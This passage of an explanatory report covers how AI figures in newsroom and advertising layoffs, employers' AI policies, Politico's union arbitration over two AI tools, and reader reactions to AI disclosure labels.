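Lower payments from readers and a large debt are together enough to explain McClatchy's September layoffs, and both predate the AI tools. AI matters more to what the company does next with newsrooms this small. Dorsey spoke of automating "non-core as well as core functions", which could well lead to replacing staff later.

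### Television companies that named the software

The clearest case of replacement comes from TEGNA, which owns local television stations. It has asked a federal judge to change an injunction in a merger dispute so it can keep installing a production system called Cuez. Editor and Publisher's *TEGNA seeks court permission for automation rollout and nearly 180 job cuts* reports that the company plans to cut nearly 180 technical director jobs and create some jobs producing content.

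A technical director switches between cameras, video clips and graphics from the control room during a live newscast. *The Tegna Way* (2026), from the industry blog FTVLive, reports that a producer at TEGNA's station in San Antonio has posted pictures of herself using Cuez to direct newscasts as well as produce them. She now does work that previously took two people.

This automation need not involve generative AI, because a program can change cameras by following a prepared running order. TEGNA's 180 jobs therefore probably don't belong in a total for generative AI, and they were not writing jobs. The change could still affect writers, because television producers write much of the newscast and now have to direct it too.

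E.W. Scripps, another owner of local stations, has been much keener to talk about AI. After it cut 12% of its workforce, its chief executive, Adam Symson, promoted AI and automation as part of an overhaul of local news (Katz, 2026, *E.W. Scripps to Become an 'AI-Powered Broadcast Journalism Company' After Sweeping Layoffs*). In October the company announced that it would eliminate another 431 positions and create more than 100 (Editor and Publisher, 2026, *Scripps eliminates 431 positions as it reshapes local news operations*).

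The jobs Scripps cut had less to do with writing than the phrase "AI-powered" suggests. *Layoffs hit Colorado TV newsrooms owned by Scripps (again)* (Hutchins, 2026) quotes a Scripps spokesperson as saying that the cuts were mainly in "traditional newscast production and station operations" and that no anchors or reporters in Denver or Colorado Springs lost their positions. People who spoke to Keys (2026) for *Scripps begins new round of layoffs impacting technical, news production roles* also linked the cuts to automated news production. Scripps does have an AI agent that turns broadcast scripts into web articles, but its cuts seem to have been mostly in the same areas as TEGNA's.

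### Mergers and lost clients at the advertising groups

Omnicom expects to end 2026 with 15,000 fewer employees, according to Economía Digital's *Omnicom prevé cerrar este año con 15.000 empleados menos* (2026). That is more than six times as many jobs as American employers cut in news in the first 11 months of the year. The figure dates from Omnicom's merger with its rival IPG, as Sostav's *Omnicom завершила сокращение штата* (2026) notes, and a merged company needs only one payroll department and one head office.

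Omnicom's accounts support that explanation. Its profit margin rose from 15.9% to 17.8% in the second quarter, mainly because of "cost reduction synergies", according to AdNews' *Omnicom improves profit margin on the back of cost cutting* (2026). Omnicom also sells its AI platform to clients, so it would have had good reason to say so if AI had produced the savings. The chief financial officer said the cuts had not touched staff who deal directly with clients. It is unclear whether that group includes copywriters, since many of them seldom meet the clients they write for.

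Reports give different reasons for the job cuts at WPP. Its staff fell from 108,000 to 99,000 during 2025, and AdNews' *‘Hundreds’ more jobs to go at WPP* (2026) links further cuts to a recovery plan that merges back offices and layers of management after the group lost clients. dpa-AFX's *WPP Reportedly Plans Up To 1,000 More Job Cuts* (2026) likewise describes an effort to streamline the group. Executive Digest's *Britânica WPP vai cortar até 1.000 postos de trabalho* (2026) attributes the same cuts to a falling advertising market and the impact of AI.

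WPP's revenue fell by 5.4% in 2025. If its staff had shrunk at the same rate, the group would have lost about 5,800 people, but it lost about 9,000. By this rough calculation, AI directly explains at most about 3,200 of the losses, and that number also includes the effects of merging back offices and selling any businesses. AI may also have contributed to the fall in revenue, because some clients may now use it to write their own copy.

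Brinsa (2026), in *Fact Brief*, finds that the five large advertising groups use AI in the same parts of their business, but their 2026 results differ. Something other than AI must therefore explain much of the difference.

### When to believe an employer that blames AI

American employers blamed AI for 142,393 job cuts in the first 11 months of 2026, or 21% of all announced cuts, according to Challenger's count as reported in CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026). The figure covers every industry, so it can't be applied to newsrooms or agencies. It also relies on the reasons employers give, and the monthly totals vary widely. In November employers blamed AI for 20,992 cuts, more than 16 times October's number. That increase came from a few large companies that announced plans that month and attributed them to AI, not from a sudden jump in how fast AI was taking over work.

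A better test is how specific the employer is. Challenger and the labour-data company Lightcast say that a plan has to name the work AI changes, according to Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026). TEGNA meets this test because it named the job and the software. USA Today Co.'s phrase "advances in technology" is too vague, and so is Dorsey's promise to take "repeated tasks off of humans", until McClatchy says which tasks and whose.

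It also helps to find out who does the work now. The Associated Press moved 19 American video producers' jobs to India in the summer of 2026, and its executive editor, Julie Pace, said the new hub there would increase the production staff. If the agency had cited only technology, outsiders might have assumed that software had replaced the American producers.

Researchers could use difference-in-differences to compare newspapers that adopted a drafting tool with similar ones that didn't. Comparing papers within McClatchy would be less convincing, because managers may push the tool hardest where they already plan to cut jobs.

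The best evidence of whether AI was behind a particular layoff may come from a union dispute. Bryan Clark, an opinion columnist who lost his job at the *Idaho Statesman*, told Columbia Journalism Review that the union would go to arbitration if McClatchy tried to use AI to make up for the missing journalists. There, the union could press for the plans and budgets from before September, which would show whether managers had counted on AI when they decided whom to lay off.

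## Who sets the rules on AI in newsrooms, and are readers told?

Employers set most of the rules on AI in newsrooms and can usually change them without asking anyone. In some American newsrooms, union contracts also give journalists a say, and one such contract led the news site Politico to shut down two AI tools. There is no good evidence yet that these contracts prevent layoffs. Readers say they want publishers to label AI-written articles, but in experiments they trust labelled articles less, so a publisher may do better by not disclosing its use of AI.

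### Employers' own policies

Employers differ more on how much AI may write than on whether a person must check the output. The table compares the rules at three employers.

| Employer | What AI may do | Check before publication | What readers see |
|---|---|---|---|
| *New York Times* | Help with research, but not write articles | Human guidance and review | A general promise of transparency |
| McClatchy | Summarise and rewrite staff articles | A reporter or editor reviews the new version | Usually a note, worded differently from paper to paper |
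| Cleveland.com | Draft articles from reporters' notes | A specialist and the reporter review the draft | A note only if the Express Desk shares the byline |

The *Times* publishes its AI principles, but its union finds them too vague. Columbia Journalism Review's *Fighting the Machine* (2026) reports that after the paper ran a book review plagiarised with the help of AI, the union complained to managers that staff are told to use AI "ethically" with little guidance on what that means.

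McClatchy previously allowed but did not require its reporters to use AI. In December 2026 it told reporters at five papers in Washington State and Idaho to use its Content Scaling Agent at least once a week to summarise their earlier work, or receive a verbal warning. *McClatchy forcing reporters to use AI at Wash., Idaho newspapers* (Buchanan, 2026) cites a report by the Poynter Institute for this.

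When an employer writes its own AI policy, it also decides whether anyone has broken it. Unions therefore want the same rules in their contracts, where an outside arbitrator can enforce them. In April 2026, managers at the *Times* struck out or changed most of the union's AI proposals, including one that would have required human oversight of any use of AI. The paper's own principles already require such oversight for generative AI in the newsroom.

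Managers say they need flexibility because the technology keeps changing. Tyson Evans, an executive at the non-profit investigative newsroom ProPublica, told Columbia Journalism Review that it was too early to make commitments in a multi-year contract. ProPublica's journalists had just held a one-day strike, partly over AI. The company has promised them only that it won't use AI to create digital replicas of their work.

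This objection is reasonable against a clause that bans particular tools, since the list could be out of date within a year. It is weaker against a clause that requires notice, negotiation and a human check, because those requirements make sense whatever the tool can do. Politico's contract had such clauses, and they covered a tool the company launched a year later.

### Politico's two tools

Politico belongs to the German publisher Axel Springer, whose chief executive, Mathias Döpfner, has said that staff need to explain themselves only when they haven't used AI, according to MediaPost's *AI Fail*. Journalists at Politico and its sister publication E&E News formed a union, the PEN Guild, in 2021 and ratified their first contract in 2024.

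The NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025) describes two main rules on AI in the journalists' contract with Politico. The company must give 60 days' notice and bargain in good faith before it introduces an AI tool that would materially affect people's duties or could lead to layoffs. Any AI used in newsgathering must also meet Politico's ethical standards and have human oversight.

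Politico published AI-written "Live Summaries" near the top of its homepage during the Democratic National Convention in August 2024, and again for that autumn's vice-presidential debate. One summary used the phrase "criminal migrants", which Politico's stylebook bars, and attributed political actions to the wrong people, according to The NewsGuild's *PEN Guild Heads to Arbitration Today Over POLITICO’s AI Violations* (2025). The union says Politico quietly removed the errors instead of following its usual corrections procedure.

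The other tool, Report-Builder, went live in March 2025. Politico developed it with CapitolAI for subscribers to Politico Pro, its service for policy professionals. Subscribers could request a report on a policy question and receive about 500 words with a headline and citations to Politico journalists' articles. Nobody at Politico read the reports before subscribers received them. The tool generated a false statement that Roe v. Wade, the abortion ruling that the US Supreme Court overturned in 2022, was still law. It also generated fictitious lobbying causes for groups that don't exist.

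The union filed its first grievances, or formal complaints that the company had broken the contract, in August 2024. They can only have concerned the convention summaries, because Report-Builder didn't exist yet. When the two sides failed to settle, the union took its complaints about both tools to arbitration, and the hearing was on 11 July 2025.

Joe Schatz, Politico's deputy editor-in-chief, testified for the company. When asked whether he would publish some of Report-Builder's faulty output as articles, he said no, because the information in it "does not reflect reality". But he argued that newsroom standards didn't apply because the tool was "outside the newsroom": product and engineering staff had built it, and editorial staff didn't review its output. The quotations come from a hearing transcript that Nieman Lab obtained, as reported in *Politico editors say AI tests shouldn’t be held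 to editorial standards* (Roush, 2025).

This defence has some merit, since nobody expects an editor to check every result of a database search. But subscribers were getting finished reports under Politico's brand, with its reporters' work cited as the source. If the argument had succeeded, any employer could have avoided a human-oversight clause by having engineers run the tool without editors.

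The arbitrator ruled for the union on 26 November 2025. He found that Politico had not given the required notice or a chance to bargain over either tool, and had published the output of both without human editing. He wrote that AI, as used in these cases, "cannot yet rival the hallmarks of human output". MediaPost describes the summary tool slightly differently, as subject to editorial control but so fast that editors could barely keep up.

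Most of what is public about the ruling comes from the union, though Politico's managers did not dispute it. They told staff that they respected the decision and would honour the contract, but did not intend to be left behind (Ponsford, 2025, *Politico journalists fight back over AI tools that published ‘glaring errors’*).

After months of further talks, Politico agreed in May 2026 to shut down Report-Builder and not to bring back Live Summaries, according to The NewsGuild's *POLITICO agrees to shut down both AI tools*. The agreement came 21 months after the first grievance. Politico had failed to give the 60 days' notice, and Report-Builder seems to have stayed available for about 14 months after its launch.

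The ruling interprets one contract, and other arbitrators don't have to follow it, although the union calls it a precedent for the whole industry. It is more likely to matter as an example that unions can cite when they negotiate their own clauses.

### Grievances and bylines at McClatchy

McClatchy's union contracts had similar notice clauses, typically of 30 days. When the company introduced the Content Scaling Agent, which runs on Anthropic's Claude, unions at the *Miami Herald*, *Sacramento Bee*, *Kansas City Star* and *Idaho Statesman* filed grievances, as did the union that represents McClatchy's papers in Washington State.

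Reporters also withheld their bylines from the AI versions, with results that vary by paper. The *Centre Daily Times* in Pennsylvania, which had no union at the time, labeled the AI versions "Reporting by", followed by the reporter's name, and "Produced with AI assistance". The *Bee*, which had ratified a contract with AI provisions in February 2026, credits such articles to an editor or just the paper's staff.

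Kathy Vetter, McClatchy's chief of staff for local news, has said that the company will use reporters' names wherever a contract doesn't forbid it. Reporters told Columbia Journalism Review that she defended this in a training session by saying that the reporter had done the work and it hurt her to give AI the credit. But a byline also shows readers who stands behind the wording. Ariane Lange, the *Bee*'s investigative reporter, has interviewed many families of people killed in traffic. She says she now has to warn them that her employer might feed their story to a chatbot and turn it into "five key takeaways".

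Bryan Clark, then an opinion writer at the *Statesman*, said reporters there feared that if they kept their names off AI versions, they would fall behind in page views, which managers track.

In the summer of 2026, the unions at the five Washington and Idaho papers won a stronger contract after more than a year of negotiations and a one-day strike. It protects reporters from AI impersonation and requires McClatchy to tell readers when it uses AI-generated content, according to the public radio station KNKX (2026). Columbia Journalism Review reports that the company also can't discipline journalists for a chatbot's mistakes. In August, journalists at the *Centre Daily Times* formed a union and won the right to withhold their bylines from AI-assisted stories without penalty.

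The five papers with the weekly quota are the same five that have the new contract. Their unions say that the quota breaches the contract and that the tool has made errors. The clauses described here cover bylines, notices to readers, discipline and replacement by AI, but none clearly lets a reporter refuse to use a tool, so the unions may have to rely on other parts of the contract.

### Reuters and other recent deals

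Journalists at the news agency Reuters came close to a strike in late 2026, after working under an expired contract since December 2025. In November, nearly 96% of the union's almost 300 members voted, and 94% of those backed a strike, according to Roush (2026), in *Reuters union has authorized a strike*. The union wanted human oversight of AI-generated content and a share of the money Reuters earns by licensing its journalism to AI companies. Managers had refused both, according to 久遠 (2026), in *ロイター記者組合、ストライキ権を94%が承認 AIライセンス収入の分配など要求*, published on a Japanese media-industry site.

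The two sides reached a tentative deal on 7 December, and members were due to vote on it the next day. *Reuters Union Averts Strike With Tentative Contract Touting 12% Wage Lift* (Lindsay, 2026) reports a 12% pay rise over three years and "new guardrails on AI". It is unclear from that phrase whether the union won either of its two demands.

The contracts and offers whose terms are known range from a duty to consult to an outright promise about jobs.

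| Employer | When | What the employer accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Politico | 2024 | 60 days' notice, bargaining and human oversight |
| ABC News | 2025 | No layoffs of current staff because of generative AI |
| McClatchy, Washington and Idaho | Summer 2026 | No replacement or impersonation by AI; disclosure to readers |
| *Seattle Times* (in negotiation) | September 2026 | AI won't interview sources or write stories |

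The *Seattle Times* offered its union a clause that would protect some jobs but not those of copy editors and photographers, among others. The union picketed the paper's offices over the omission, according to *Seattle Times journalists picket over AI* (Kaste, 2026).

### What the clauses can do, and for whom

The Politico case shows that a contract can force an employer to negotiate and can get a tool removed. Contract clauses at McClatchy have kept reporters' names off AI versions of their stories, where they would otherwise probably have appeared.

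It is much harder to show that a clause saved anyone's job. In September 2026, a few months after winning the contract that bars replacement by AI, the *Idaho Statesman* union lost 10 of its 22 members to McClatchy's layoffs. McClatchy also cut seven positions at its four Washington papers. If all seven were members, the union lost 17 of its 52 members across the five papers. The clause doesn't help if the company cuts jobs for other reasons, or says that it does. ABC's promise has the same weakness, because the union would have to prove that generative AI caused a layoff.

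Comparing newsrooms that have AI clauses with similar ones that don't would give better evidence. McClatchy would suit this comparison, but the NewsGuild's count of the September layoffs leaves out the non-union papers.

Most journalists have no such protection. Only about one in six American journalists belonged to a union in 2022, according to Columbia Journalism Review.

Freelance copywriters have no contract of this kind. They negotiate with clients individually, and in the United States antitrust law generally stops independent contractors from bargaining as a group over their rates. A freelancer can ask a client to promise notice before switching to a chatbot, but the client can hire someone else, or nobody. If a client insists on AI, the freelancer can only accept that or turn down the job.

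### How readers react to labels

The audit of American newspapers found that readers rarely learn that AI helped write an article. Most people say they want to know, but labels seem to make them trust the article less, even when nothing is wrong with it.

Toff and Simon (2023), in *Or They Could Just Not Use It?*, showed about 1,500 Americans AI-generated news articles. Participants who saw a label disclosing the use of AI trusted the news less than those who didn't, although they didn't rate the articles as less accurate or fair. The drop came mostly from people who already trusted the news and knew more about how journalism works, presumably the readers most likely to pay for it. Yet more than 80% of participants said news organisations should tell readers when they use AI.

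In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, Altay and Gilardi (2024) tested headlines on almost 5,000 people in the United States and Britain. People thought headlines labeled as AI-generated were less accurate and were less willing to share them, whether the headlines were true or false and whether a person or a machine had written them. The AI label's effect was about a third as large as that of a label calling the headline false.

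Altay and Gilardi also found that this was because people assumed "AI-generated" meant AI had written the headline entirely, without supervision. That assumption is wrong for most newsrooms, since nearly all of them keep a person involved, but it is a reasonable guess for someone with no other information. In *Generative AI and News Report 2025*, a Reuters Institute survey of six countries, only 33% of people thought journalists always or often check AI output before publishing it. About 12% were comfortable with news made entirely by AI, compared with 62% for news made entirely by people.

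Both experiments are limited because participants judged articles and headlines in a questionnaire, not in a newspaper they had read for years. People may also have become more used to AI since then. The experiments measured only the immediate effect of a label, and the benefit of honesty might take years to appear.

Mahadevan and Holan, by contrast, say that research by Poynter and the University of Minnesota shows that disclosure is crucial to trust. Both findings can be true, because readers may trust a labelled article less than an unlabelled one but be far angrier if they discover that a publisher hid its use of AI. Mahadevan and Holan were writing about Cleveland.com's unlabelled AI videos, which drew many angry comments on Instagram, some about the missing label. Chris Quinn, the site's editor, dismissed the comments as trolling and said that what counted was whether people watched.

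### The cost of being honest

A publisher loses a little trust with every article it labels as AI-written, but if it doesn't label them, it loses trust only if somebody finds out. Suppose a newspaper would lose 20 subscribers a month by labelling its AI text, and 1,000 at once if readers discovered unlabelled AI text. It would then lose fewer subscribers on average by not labelling, as long as the chance of discovery in any month is below 2%. The chance is probably well below that for small local papers, because few people run their articles through a detector.

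AI labels also become less useful when some publishers don't disclose their use of AI. If only careful publishers label AI articles, the labeled articles will tend to be ones that somebody has checked, while many unchecked AI articles will carry no label. Readers may then assume that a person wrote the unlabeled ones.

Some editors reject labels for reasons other than cost. Quinn argues that readers should judge the finished article and hold the paper responsible for it, whatever software it used, and points out that the paper never disclosed its use of Excel either. The experiments give this view some support, because labels led people to doubt true headlines written by a person.

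If a newspaper had to disclose every use of AI, it would have to label an article even if the reporter had only used software to transcribe an interview or a chatbot to check the grammar. More than half of journalists use AI, so labels might appear on most articles, and readers would soon ignore them.

European law is partly in line with this argument. The EU's AI Act requires disclosure of AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and somebody holds editorial responsibility for it. A newsroom that works the way Cleveland.com says it does would probably be exempt.

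The comparison with Excel is flawed, though, because a language model, unlike a spreadsheet, can make up a quotation. The exemption also depends on review taking place, which readers can't check. Cleveland.com's own rule relies on the named reporter having approved the text, yet the site put Kaitlin Durbin's name on an article she had never seen.

More specific labels might reduce the loss of trust without hiding the use of AI. In Toff and Simon's experiment, most of that loss disappeared when the article listed the sources that the AI had used. Altay and Gilardi's results suggest that it would also help to say what a person did. McClatchy's papers use the label "Produced with AI assistance", which could mean anything from a corrected comma to a complete draft. A note such as "AI drafted this article from our reporter's interviews, and she checked it before publication" would correct the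 assumption that nobody supervised the AI. It would also give editors a reason to make sure that the reporter had checked the draft, because otherwise the note would be false.
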